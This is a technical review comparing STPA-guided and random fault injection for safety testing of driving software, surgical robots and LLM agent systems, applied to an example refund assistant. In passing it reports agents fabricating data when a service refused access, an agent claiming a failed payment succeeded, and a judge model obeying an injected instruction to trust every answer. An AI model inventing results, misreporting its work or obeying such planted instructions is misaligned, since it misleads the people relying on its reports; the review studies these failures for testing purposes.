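Where no rule can predict the result, the team can search by running the product, as SAHARA does. The analysts choose the location and fault type, and the program tries different settings. For a false note in memory, it could try 15 wordings at each of 10 moments, or 150 settings. Trying each setting twice would take 300 runs, as many as the plan allows for ten ordinary faults.

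The program needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to a hazard. If it records only whether the shop made a wrong payment, most settings will score zero and the search will have nothing to guide it. A better score would count the safeguards the error got past. A false note would score one point if it misled the agent, and another if the checking model also accepted the proposal. The program could then try more settings like the ones that scored well.

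The team should repeat the settings that looked most dangerous in fresh runs before reporting how often they cause hazards. Suppose the team runs each of 150 settings twice, and every setting has a 10 percent chance of causing a hazard in each run. One or two settings would probably cause a hazard in both runs by chance, and a team that stopped there would report a hazard rate of 100 percent for them.

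## Experiments comparing STPA-guided with random injection

The refund plan assumes that faults chosen with STPA reveal more than faults chosen at random. Rubaiyat and colleagues tested this assumption most directly, in an experiment on the driver-assistance system openpilot. They injected faults at moments derived from an STPA, then injected the same number into the same variables at random moments. They concluded that the STPA-derived timing worked better, but their figures support this only weakly. Later experiments suggest that a fault's location and duration can matter more than its starting time.

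### The openpilot experiment

The STPA covered three hazards: the car getting too close to the vehicle ahead, braking to a stop with no vehicle ahead, and leaving its lane. Rubaiyat and colleagues described the contexts with two numbers. Headway time is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's speed, and they took 2 to 3 seconds as the safe minimum. Relative speed is the car's speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead, so it is positive when the car is gaining on that vehicle.

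| Headway time | Is the car gaining? | Hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Short | No | None |
| Short | Yes | Accelerating, or failing to brake (too close) |
| Long | No | Braking, or failing to accelerate (needless stop) |
| Long | Yes | Accelerating, or failing to brake (too close) |

These contexts are coarse, so a car slowly gaining on a distant vehicle gets the same entry as one about to hit the vehicle ahead.

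The simulated car started at 60 mph behind another vehicle. In the five scenarios, that vehicle drove at a steady 40 mph, drove at a steady 25 mph, sped up and then slowed down, slowed down and then sped up, or slowed to a stop. Rubaiyat and colleagues set up 1,128 faults in each scenario, 5,640 in all, and another 5,640 with random triggers. The faults included false radar readings, wrong speeds and steering angles, wrong lane positions, and camera images with added rain, fog or mud.

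All of these faults affect what the car perceives. The control structure shows that the controller depends on its sensors, but field data also influenced the choice of faults. In an earlier study, perception problems accounted for about 44 percent of reported disengagements, in which a self-driving car's automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Because both groups of faults used the same variables, the experiment can test whether STPA helps testers choose when to inject a fault, but not whether it helps them choose where.

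The two groups also differed in how long the faults lasted. An STPA-triggered fault stopped when its context ended, while a randomly triggered fault continued until the end of the run.

### Two ways to count the hazards

| | STPA triggers | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Faults set up | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults activated | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Share of activated faults (hazard coverage) | 35.8% | 29.0% |
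| Share of all faults set up | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert | 402 | 877 |

The STPA triggers had higher hazard coverage than the random triggers in all five scenarios. But they produced fewer hazards in total, and fewer in four of the five scenarios, because in about a third of the runs the context never occurred, so the fault never started.

The count that matters depends on whether a tester can skip the runs in which the fault never starts. A run took about 4.5 minutes on average, so each group needed roughly 423 hours. Random triggers produced 3.9 hazards an hour and STPA triggers produced 3.1. If Rubaiyat and colleagues had skipped the 1,962 runs in which the fault never started, the STPA triggers would have produced 4.8 an hour. They might have been able to skip those runs in a simulator that behaves the same way every time, because one fault-free run of each scenario would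 show which contexts occur.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, repeats the claim that STPA reduced the number of faults to consider. But Rubaiyat and colleagues set up the same number of faults in both groups and didn't measure how many faults a tester could safely leave out.

Random triggers were also better at exposing silent failures. In runs with a hazard, openpilot gave no alert 53.7 percent of the time with random triggers, compared with 30.5 percent with STPA triggers. Much of the difference came from the scenario in which the vehicle ahead stopped completely, where 323 of the 431 hazards with random triggers came without an alert.

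### Where the advantage came from

The results varied greatly by fault type:

| Fault | Hazard coverage, STPA triggers | Hazard coverage, random triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane positions | 99.8% (539 of 540) | 78.3% (470 of 600) |
| Rain in the camera image | 92.9% (130 of 140) | 67.5% (135 of 200) |
| Mud or snow on the camera | 51.4% (72 of 140) | 37.0% (74 of 200) |
| Ghost vehicle on the radar | 21.9% (34 of 155) | 14.2% (88 of 620) |
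| Random errors in radar readings | 35.6% (154 of 432) | 54.2% (260 of 480) |
| Vehicle ahead missing from the radar | 8.3% (9 of 108) | 32.5% (39 of 120) |
| Fog, blur or changed brightness | 0% (0 of 405) | 0.5% (3 of 580) |

STPA triggers had higher coverage than random triggers for nine of the 17 fault types in the full results, and lower coverage for seven. The remaining type, a wrong distance from the camera alone, accounted for 980 of the 5,640 faults in each group but caused no hazard in either, because openpilot relied mainly on its radar for distance.

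The advantage came entirely from faults that mainly affect steering, such as wrong lane positions and rain. For these, hazard coverage was 55.3 percent with STPA triggers and 41.3 percent with random ones. For faults that mainly affect speed or the distance to the vehicle ahead, coverage was 18.8 percent with STPA triggers and 21.1 percent with random ones.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if the contexts explained the results. Rubaiyat and colleagues defined them by distance and speed, which have little to do with staying in a lane. A simpler explanation is that some random faults started too late. A car given wrong lane positions almost always leaves its lane if it has enough time, and Rubaiyat and colleagues suggest that random timing may not give a fault enough chance to spread. Starting every steering fault early in the run might have worked as well as using STPA.

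The mix of faults also favoured the STPA group. Wrong lane positions, the most dangerous type, made up 15 percent of the activated faults in that group and 11 percent in the random group. If each fault type had the same weight in both groups, hazard coverage with STPA triggers would be 31.4 percent instead of 35.8, compared with 29.0 percent for random triggers. Without the lane-position faults, coverage is 24.8 percent with STPA triggers and 23.1 percent with random ones. Rubaiyat and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone relies on the difference, and these calculations support their caution.

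### What hazard coverage hides

Hazard coverage is useful for learning how a product responds once a fault has started. But the openpilot results show that it is a poor way to compare two methods if one often fails to start its faults.

It can also mislead a team that compares two versions of a product. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, criticise a related measure, fault coverage, which is the share of faults that a program survives. They studied programs with added protection against flipped memory bits. They argue that researchers should stop using fault coverage to compare programs and instead estimate the total number of failures across the whole fault space.

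The refund assistant shows why the total matters. Suppose 324 of its 3,240 single faults (10 percent) lead to a hazard when activated. The shop then adds a reporting component with six interfaces and 1,080 possible faults, all harmless. Hazard coverage over the whole fault space falls to 7.5 percent, although the assistant still has 324 dangerous faults.

In using the total, Schirmeier and colleagues assume that every fault in the space is equally likely, which is reasonable for memory bits hit by radiation but not for an agent's tools. A payment service may time out every day and return another customer's record once a year. The refund team should therefore report how many different faults led to a hazard, along with their severity and occurrence ratings.

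### Starting time and duration

In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on a later version of openpilot. They studied deliberate attacks instead of accidental faults and simulated a driver who takes over about 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem. No hazards occurred without an attack. The percentages below are shares of all runs, including any in which the attack never triggered, so they aren't inflated by leaving those runs out.

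| Start | Duration | Runs | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 14,400 | 39.8% |
| Random | 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | 53.5% |
| Set by context | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | 26.9% |
| Set by context | Set by context | 1,440 | 83.4% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the 83.4 percent result, which is far above any of the random baselines. However, the first and third rows differ only in how the starting time was chosen, and the context-based start produced fewer hazards than the random one. The large gain appeared only when the context also determined how long the attack lasted. Zhou and colleagues also chose the injected values differently in the last group, but that explains little of the gap, because the rate was still 76.6 percent without that change.

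Starting time did matter for some attacks. In the example that Zhou and colleagues plot, unwanted acceleration caused a hazard only if it started within a certain part of the run and lasted at least 1.5 seconds. A tester who starts the fault at the right time but ends it too soon may wrongly conclude that the product can cope with it.

Openpilot gave no warning in 99.7 percent of the hazards in the last group. Avoiding warnings was one of the aims of the attack, so this figure shows how well an attacker could do that, not how often openpilot would miss an accidental fault.

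### Separating where from when

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the effects of location and timing separately. They flipped two bits in the weights of openpilot's driving model. They chose the weights in one of three ways: at random, by picking those that mattered most to the model's general accuracy, or by searching for changes that would most distort the car's path. They started each kind of fault either at a random time or in a context derived from STPA.

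| How they chose the weights | Too close, random time | Too close, STPA context | Out of lane, random time | Out of lane, STPA context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| From the 20 most important | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
| By searching for dangerous changes | 31% | 42.25% | 68% | 76% |

The choice of weights affected the hazard rate far more than the timing of the faults. With random timing, replacing random weights with carefully chosen ones raised the rate of the first hazard from 0.5 to 31 percent. Using the STPA context to time the faults raised it by another 11 points. When the weights were poorly chosen, the car left its lane no more often than in runs without a fault, even with good timing. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore contradict their claim that context-based timing consistently increased hazards for every method.

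Their main claim is that the full method finds 29.56 times as many hazards as the strongest baseline. That number equals the sum of the full method's two hazard rates (42.25 + 76 = 118.25) divided by the same sum for the 20 most important weights at random times (3 + 1 = 4). With the weights chosen by the method's search, STPA timing raises the sum from 99 to 118.25, or about 19 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the search, which doesn't use STPA.

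The timing may matter slightly more than that. Zhao and colleagues drew their random times from a 20-second period in which the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead, so the baseline was partly informed. The STPA timing also cut the average time from fault to hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. It had less effect on crashes, raising forward collisions from 21.5 to 24.5 percent and side collisions from 59 to 61 percent.

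They also tried the method on a newer version of openpilot, 0.10.3. The chosen weights caused the two hazards in 35 and 50 percent of runs, but the experiment had no group with random timing, so it doesn't show whether the contexts helped.

The openpilot studies aren't fully independent. Homa Alemzadeh was an author of the 2018 and 2022 papers, and Xugui Zhou, who led the 2022 work, was also an author of the 2026 paper. A comparison by researchers with no connection to the method would be more convincing.

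### Surgical robots

STPA-guided fault injection began with RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon controls from a console. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, applied the method to the robot in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015). They read almost 1,500 accident reports from US regulators to define the accidents and hazards, then used the causes identified with STPA to choose which software functions to disturb, which variables to change and when.

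Alemzadeh and colleagues simulated 45 scenarios by injecting faults at 25 places in the robot's software, for a total of 2,146 injections. Most of the faults either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it could record what happened, so they repeated selected scenarios and wrote down the results by hand. Some faults made the arms jump so abruptly that cables broke, and each broken cable took almost an hour to repair.

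The most useful finding was that nobody had built the feedback connection from the motors and brakes to a separate safety controller, which the robot's original specification required. The start-up phase was also unmonitored, and one fault during it drove an instrument into the floor of the surgical area. The scenarios resembled real incidents with a commercial robot, including one in which repeated system errors forced surgeons to switch to open surgery three and a half hours into an operation.

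The study shows that STPA can lead testers to faults with serious effects in software that already has several safety mechanisms. It had no random-injection group, so we can't tell from it whether STPA chose better faults than random selection would have.

Some of its contexts are especially relevant to AI products because they describe a disagreement between two parts of the system instead of a physical measurement. For example, a motor command is hazardous if the software's record shows that the surgeon has released the foot pedal while the safety controller's record shows that it is pressed. In one scenario, a fault made the software act as if the safety controller were in an emergency stop. The software then stopped too and no longer sent the regular signal the safety controller needed, so the controller really did stop the robot.

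The control software had to finish each cycle within a millisecond, and pausing it to inject a fault made the instruments shake. Alemzadeh and colleagues had to build the faults into the control code instead. An injector for the refund assistant could cause a similar problem. If it delayed the payment tool's reply past 30 seconds, the agent would resend its command, even when the tester had meant to inject a different fault.

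Later work moved RAVEN II experiments into a simulator. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) used 115 simulated demonstrations, some with faults in the gripper's angle or position, to test a system that detects unsafe movements. The paper didn't compare ways of choosing those faults.

### When random selection does as well

Two other studies compared systematic with random selection without using STPA. *EAST* tested robot arms in simulation with eight kinds of fault based on published accounts of unsafe behaviour. It compared three methods of choosing tests, with 600 tests for each method. The first spread its tests across all 74 valid combinations of task, robot software and fault type. The second drew valid tests at random from the same eight kinds of fault, and the third always used the first fault that applied.

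The systematic method caused a safety violation in 35.3 percent of its valid tests, and the random method in 36.1 percent. The systematic method obtained valid results for more of the planned combinations, 63 compared with 53 to 59 in each repetition. But across all repetitions, the random method revealed 39 distinct kinds of failure and the systematic method 27.

The method that always used the first applicable fault had the highest violation rate, 41.3 percent, but it found only eight distinct failures. A team that ranked the methods by hazard coverage would choose this method even though it kept finding the same few problems.

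Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, planted three faults in a simulated self-driving car and sent it through a road junction. They compared random selection of weather and traffic combinations with a systematic method that favoured the combinations it had used least. They expected the systematic method to expose more failures because their faults were harder to find than those in an earlier study. Random selection exposed more, although the systematic method covered more situations in the same computing time. They cite two earlier studies that also found no significant benefit from systematic selection.

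Neither study is direct evidence against STPA, because spreading tests evenly is different from concentrating them on hazards. But random selection is clearly a stronger alternative than it first appears, especially when it draws from a list that experts have already prepared. In *EAST*, the random method used the same eight fault types as the systematic one.

### What carries over to language-model products

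None of these experiments used an LLM agent that calls software tools. *EAST* came closest, because one of its two kinds of robot software followed written instructions. In one test, the fault changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot first released the container in the wrong position but later completed the original task, so a check on the final result alone would have missed the violation.

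The driving contexts don't apply directly to an agent that makes payments. A program can calculate headway time at any moment, but there is no similar measurement of how close an agent is to making a wrong payment. Disagreements between records, like those in the surgical robot, are a better model. A test program can compare the agent's memory with the test bank account after every step and inject a fault when, for example, the bank is already processing a payment but the agent's context contains no confirmation of it.

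Random timing would probably work less well for agents than it did for openpilot. A car's sensors report continuously, so every random fault in the 2018 experiment took effect. An agent reads a tool's reply only when it calls the tool. Suppose a refund case has ten steps and the agent looks up the order only in the fourth. A lookup fault that starts at a random step would take effect in 40 percent of runs if it lasts to the end of the run, and in 10 percent if it lasts one step. A fault triggered by the lookup would take effect whenever the agent makes the call.

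The context can also change between the trigger and the fault. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), which describes small-drone tests based on a hazard analysis, separates failed tests from invalid ones, including those that ran in the wrong context because of a delay. The refund team should likewise count a run as invalid if the payment finishes before the fault takes effect. Such a run activates the fault but doesn't test what happens during a payment.

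The evidence from driving suggests that the team should first choose a fault's location and content, then its duration, and then refine its starting time. For example, a 20-second delay in the payment tool's reply is harmless whenever it starts, but a 40-second delay in the first reply can cause a double payment.

To test whether its own STPA triggers help, the team should give both groups the same faults, orders and durations, and vary only the trigger. A comparison with the 15 random faults in the refund plan tests more than the triggers, because the team also draws those faults' locations and types at random. For either comparison, the team should report hazards both per run and per activated fault, and count how many different faults caused them.

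## Checking the analysis against what injection finds

The openpilot experiments used fault injection to compare ways of timing a fault. A product team can also use its injection results to check its hazard analysis, by counting how many of the predicted hazards occur and how many others it failed to predict. For the check to be fair, the team has to write down its predictions before the first run.

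### Predictions that can turn out wrong

Each prediction should name the fault, the hazard it will lead to and how many of the 30 runs will end that way. The refund team already has three people's guesses for each fault and can use the middle one. Someone should then save the list where nobody can edit it.

A team that scores its analysis against broadly worded hazards would seem to have foreseen almost everything. For example, "the shop pays money it doesn't owe" covers much of what can go wrong with a refund. The refund team should therefore count a hazard as foreseen only if a worksheet entry gives the right location, fault type and hazard.

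The team also has to decide in advance how many bad runs count as a hazard, because the assistant makes a wrong decision in 2 percent of ordinary cases. If the team requires at least 4 out of 30, a harmless fault will look dangerous only about 0.3 percent of the time. But if a fault causes a hazard in one run in ten, the team will miss it about two times in three.

### A score for the refund assistant

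Here are six results from the refund plan, all illustrative:

| Fault | Source | Prediction | Result in 30 runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date is 60 days too late | STPA | Wrong payment (H1) in 12 | H1 in 14 | Foreseen |
| Payment reply takes 40 seconds | STPA | Double payment (H1) in 12 | H1 in 26 | Foreseen, but rate far too low |
| Memory returns another customer's notes | FMEA | Private data in the reply (H4) in 10 | No hazard | Never appeared |
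| Payment tool returns an error | Random, also in the FMEA | Late refund, severity 3 | Agent says it has paid and closes the case (H2) in 11 | Severity ranked too low |
| Saving a note to memory fails | Random | None | Agent repeats its last steps and pays twice (H1) in 9 | Missed |
| Classifier's label arrives as a number | Random | None | Agent ignores the refund request (H2) in 17 | Missed |

Both misses come from the random part of the plan, because faults taken from the worksheets can't show what the worksheets left out. Real incidents can also reveal misses.

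The payment error was on the FMEA worksheet, but the team had expected only a delay. Injection doesn't measure severity, but it showed that the team had judged the severity of the wrong effect.

A predicted hazard that never appears is harder to interpret. The injector's records show whether the other customer's notes reached the agent. If they did, the agent may have detected the wrong name, which it might not do if the two customers shared a surname. Zero hazards in 30 runs is also compatible with a true rate of almost one in ten, so the entry should stay on the worksheet.

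The whole plan gives two scores. One is the share of hazard predictions that came true. If the team predicted a hazard for 50 of its 70 chosen faults and 35 of those 50 caused one, that share is 70 percent.

The team can use the random runs to check how many of the dangerous faults it foresaw. Suppose it injects 450 random faults once each, and 14 of the runs end in a hazard. About nine of the 450 runs would have ended in a hazard even without a fault, so the team repeats each of the 14 faults 30 times, which takes seven hours. It finds that five of the faults are dangerous and that three of those five were on a worksheet.

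Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, since three out of five is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Narrowing that to 15 points either way would take about 40 dangerous faults, or 3,600 random runs not counting repeats, so the team should calculate the score from several rounds combined. The score may also make the analysis look better than it is, because trying each fault once mostly reveals faults that nearly always cause a hazard, and those may be the easiest to foresee.

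### Studies that predicted first

Chaos engineers already work in a similar way. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes their method as stating hypotheses about how a system will withstand faults, then testing them by injecting those faults. The investment company Vanguard derives its hypotheses from an adapted FMEA. According to AWS, Vanguard's engineers predict how the system will respond to each failure scenario and then run the experiment.

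In an example from Yakomin's slides about Vanguard's method, the team predicts that if the database becomes unavailable, the service will fail to save new data but will still answer requests from its own cache. The team agrees on this prediction before anyone shuts down the database in a test environment. Counting how many such predictions come true would score the FMEA without extra experiments.

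In a study of driving software, DriveFI predicted that 561 faults were dangerous, and 460 of them caused a hazard in simulation. In the 2018 experiment on openpilot, another driving system, about 36 percent of the activated faults with STPA triggers caused a hazard. Neither figure shows how many dangerous faults the predictions missed.

Few if any studies score an STPA or FMEA in this way for language-model products. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) recorded their predictions before injecting tool errors into agents built on 13 open models, but the predictions were about remedies rather than hazards. They tested whether an agent recovers better if the error appears somewhere other than in the tool's reply. They publicly registered one of their plans and kept time-ordered records of the others.

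Several predictions came true. Moving the error into a separate note made five of six models take the right next action more often, and so did adding a sentence of advice to the tool's reply. But the version that performed best in the first study also removed the failed call from the conversation, and it broke the limit Woo and colleagues had set on the number of pointless calls. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept calling tools after errors that no further call could fix. The instruction "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases, while a new user message after the failed call stopped it in 59.

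Based on this surprise, Woo and colleagues predicted for their next study that the agent would stop if they kept the failed call and added a new message. It did, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B behaved the same way, stopping correctly in 95 percent of cases with no changes, 2 percent with the first version and 100 percent with this revised version. They also predicted that the revised version would do better on real coding sessions. It did for one of the two models they tested it on (57.8 against 45.6 percent) but not for the other.

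When a data service refused access, a coding agent sometimes invented the data and wrote a results file anyway, which was the most worrying behaviour in the study. This happened in 5 of 12 runs without the revised error message and in none of 12 with it. An analyst using STPA to ask what an agent might do with missing feedback would probably list a made-up answer, but would have no basis for estimating how often it would happen.

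Xu also specified 44 comparisons in advance. In those, as in the tests with lost replies, the full version of the agent software never repeated an action. But preventing repeats can leave actions unresolved, because the full version doesn't mark an action as finished until it has saved a record of it. When Xu made that step fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

An STPA that included the record-keeper as a controller would have found this, since the record-keeper can withhold a "finished" signal that the agent needs. Nobody could have predicted the 75 percent figure from the design alone, because it depends on Xu's mix of faults. Xu made the save fail at four points, 25 times each, and failures at three of those points always left the action unresolved.

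Xu marked runs as unknown if the records couldn't confirm the intended fault, which is also worth copying. If the refund team counted such runs as free of hazards, it would wrongly conclude that some of its predictions had failed.

### Injecting faults into a model of the system

A team can also work out a fault's effects before building anything. Grunske, Winter and colleagues (2011), in *Experience with Fault Injection Experiments for FMEA*, injected component failures into a formal model of a system. They wrote each safety requirement as a logical formula, and a program called a model checker searched for a sequence of events that would violate it. Any sequence it finds shows how the failure leads to the hazard, which is the information that belongs in the effects column of an FMEA. They tried this on three medium-sized case studies.

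This method would suit the refund assistant's ordinary software. The team could model the payment queue, the approval limit and the rule that the agent tries again after 30 seconds. A model checker would soon find the double payment, in which the agent sends one command at 0 seconds and another at 30, before the first reply arrives at 40.

The LLM is harder to model, and the simplest choice is to let it propose any refund at any time. If the model checker then finds no way to reach a hazard, the safeguards hold whatever the LLM does, provided the formal model is accurate. If it finds one, the team doesn't yet know whether the real agent would take it, and has to inject the fault to find out. An arrow missing from the control structure will probably be missing from the formal model too.

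### When messages between agents go wrong

Teams can also check their method against published injection studies by asking, for each main finding, whether a careful STPA or FMEA of the same system would have identified the problem or predicted its size. The test is fairer if the analyst gets only the system description and the list of faults, and ranks the faults before seeing the results. Once people know a result, some guide word always seems to cover it.

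*When Messages Go Wrong*, from October 2026, would suit this exercise. It covers more than 29,000 runs in which teams of agents worked on 100 tasks, including website administration, programming and office work. The injector lost, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2 percent ended in failure. The workflow made an enormous difference:

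| Workflow | How the evidence travels | Tasks completed despite a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | From the worker to a verifier, then to the agent that decides | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | From the worker to a supervisor that decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | As in the sequential workflow, with a second copy sent straight to the agent that decides | 53.0% |

The overall failure rate is almost exactly the average of the rates for these three workflows, so it depends on which workflows the researchers chose. With flat workflows alone, it would have been about 47 percent.

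The design of the experiment also favoured the flat workflow. Its worker sent a second copy of one message before the injector changed anything, and five of the six kinds of fault affected that message. The flat workflow completed about 66 percentage points more tasks than the others when that message was lost, but the difference was less than one point when an earlier message was lost. In a follow-up test where the fault reached every route, the flat workflow failed all 18 runs.

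An STPA would have identified this weakness, because the control structure shows that the deciding agent has only one source of evidence. For a lost message, it could even have predicted the size of the effect, since an agent that can't finish without the evidence and has no other way to get it will fail nearly every time. An FMEA with one row per agent might miss the problem because no agent has failed, so the team would need a row for each message.

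In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat workflow recovered 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failures, while switching to another model recovered 0.2 to 4.5 percent. Iannillo and colleagues also found that a larger model was no better at tolerating tool faults. A stronger model than the three in the message study might still make better use of the evidence that reaches it.

Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent. The share was 76.2 percent for partial content, 26.3 percent for altered content, and zero when the final evidence never arrived. The guide word "incomplete" leads an analyst to partial content, which had the highest silent share of these faults. The analyst would probably also expect a missing message to be easier to notice than a shortened one, but could only guess at the percentages.

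The second route for the evidence hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 percent of sequential runs and 16.6 percent of flat runs. Because the flat workflow had far fewer failures of other kinds, silent ones made up 51.6 percent of its failures, compared with 18.6 percent in the sequential workflow. If the shop added a second route for its order records, it could lower some occurrence ratings but should not change the detection ratings for wrong or incomplete content.

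An analyst would probably have struggled most with the order of severity, which changed with the task. These are the failure rates in the flat workflow:

| Task | Altered content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Discussion forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Fixing code | 3.1% | 100% |

This is partly because of how the researchers defined success. The forum, office and coding tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so a run could fail even with the right answer. Still, any single FMEA rating for "damaged message" would be badly wrong for at least one of these tasks.

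A workflow's name is also a poor basis for predictions. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) put mistakes into agents' answers and found that hierarchical teams coped best, with performance falling by 5.5 percent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent for two other structures. In those hierarchies, two agents below the leader could discuss the work with each other. The supervisor in the message study had only one worker, so no other agent could supply the missing evidence. A diagram with arrows between the agents would have shown this difference.

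### Faults in instructions and model replies

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems, each running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. One system writes code in a fixed sequence of steps, another answers questions about tables and checks its own answers, and in the third, two agents shop online together. The score is the share of tasks the agents still solve with a fault injected, out of those they solve without one.

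The coding system, the only one with a suitable message channel, kept more than 93 percent of its successes when messages were repeated, looped or misdirected. The message study's far worse results are consistent with this, because losing a message removes information that an extra message leaves in place. A single worksheet row for "communication fault" would cover both kinds of fault and so be too broad to rate.

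The most surprising result came when they told the table system's judge to trust every answer, then put errors into the answers. With GPT-5, the system kept only 6.32 percent of its successes, compared with 70.61 percent with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 did better when no faults were injected, but it followed the bad instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answers.

An STPA would have identified bad instructions as a reason for a judge to approve a wrong answer. But most teams would have expected a stronger model to reduce that risk, and so would have wrongly ranked the version with the weaker model as riskier. The result suggests that the shop should retest its checking model after an upgrade, but it comes from one system with one run per task, so it doesn't show that stronger models are generally worse at checking.

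Some of the low scores in *MAS-FIRE* are weak evidence about robustness. One type of fault makes the user's request vague, for example by changing "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately". No agent could reliably produce the answer to the original request after that, and a sensible one would ask what the user meant. A team shouldn't count it as a success for its analysis when it predicts failures that the test makes unavoidable.

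AgentChaos, a fault injector released in 2026, changes the replies that agents receive from their language model. It offers 65 fault settings, and its developers tested it on five agent systems and four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, success rates fell by an average of 34 to 49 percentage points in MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed sequence of agents, and by 7 to 21 points in AutoGen, whose agents converse. In systems with a fixed sequence, one early fault could lower the success rate by up to 84 points. An analyst who followed the arrows in a diagram of the system would expect early errors to spread, but not to that extent.

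In the AgentChaos results, replies cut off partway did the most harm. The prediction in the software's documentation was that faults that change a reply's content would be the most dangerous, because they look like valid output. Garbled text, which counts as a content change, was the only fault in the model's written replies that lowered scores by less than 7 points. Broken characters are probably easy for an agent to notice.

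The project overstates how far an agent system's design determines its robustness regardless of the model. The project reports that the systems rank in the same order with all four models, but the order changes in its own figures for one coding benchmark. MapCoder lost the most with every model, but a system in which agents debate lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. The refund team could therefore use the diagram to predict that a long chain is fragile, but shouldn't assume that a finer ranking will hold for a different model.

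Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, reached a different conclusion about which faults matter most. Of the faults tested separately, rate limits, where a service refuses calls after receiving too many, lowered success the most. Success was 2.5 percentage points lower with rate limits than with a mixture of faults. The benchmark tests agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and these results come from 1,280 runs on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

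With 80 runs for each type of fault, a 2.5-point difference is only two runs. That doesn't justify moving rate limits up the worksheet, especially since agents in *AgentCheck* handled tool errors much better than bad data.

Gupta also found that simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9 percent), while agents that reflected on their failures before trying again recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3 percent). An analyst might well have predicted that the reflecting agents would recover more often, and these results are not enough to reject that prediction, because a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two designs were equally good.

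### Revising the analysis after a surprise

The failed memory save exposed a gap in the control structure, which has an arrow for the note that the agent writes but none for the reply that reports whether the save worked. That reply led the agent to repeat the payment. The results from *MAS-FIRE* point to another missing arrow, because the refund team's settings in the diagram don't include the checking model's instructions. Adding both arrows raises the number of interfaces from 18 to 20 and the number of possible single faults from 3,240 to 3,600.

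The team should then look for the same cause elsewhere. The worksheet already listed a second payment as an unsafe control action, but not a failed save as a reason for it. A failure in any other step after the payment could cause the same problem. For instance, the agent might also pay again if its reply to the customer fails to send, which gives the team a new fault to inject.

The payment error needs a new row in the FMEA, for an agent that reports a failed payment as paid. The old row can stay, because in the other 19 runs the refund was only late. If the team rates the new failure 6 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 8 for detection, its risk priority number is 240, the highest on the worksheet, compared with 21 for the old row.

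The occurrence rating shouldn't come straight from the injection results. The agent made this mistake in 11 of 30 runs, but all 30 runs included an injected payment error. If the payment tool returns an error in 1 percent of real refunds, the agent will make the mistake in about 0.37 percent of refunds.

In the next round, the team could give 25 of the 100 places to random faults instead of 15, since two of the five dangerous faults that random injection revealed were missing from the worksheets. The team could free the extra ten places by dropping chosen faults whose results all three people guessed correctly. It should keep the test with another customer's notes, but use two customers who share a surname.

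The team should write new predictions for this round and score only those about faults it hasn't injected before. Otherwise its score will improve just because it remembers the earlier results.

Faults from the last round are useful for testing repairs. Suppose the shop gives every refund a fixed identifier, so that the payment tool can reject a repeated command. The test bank should then show only one payment after a 40-second reply or a failed memory save. But after a failed save, the agent still has no note of the refund. The tester should therefore open a second conversation as the same customer, ask for the money again, and check whether the agent creates a new identifier and pays again.
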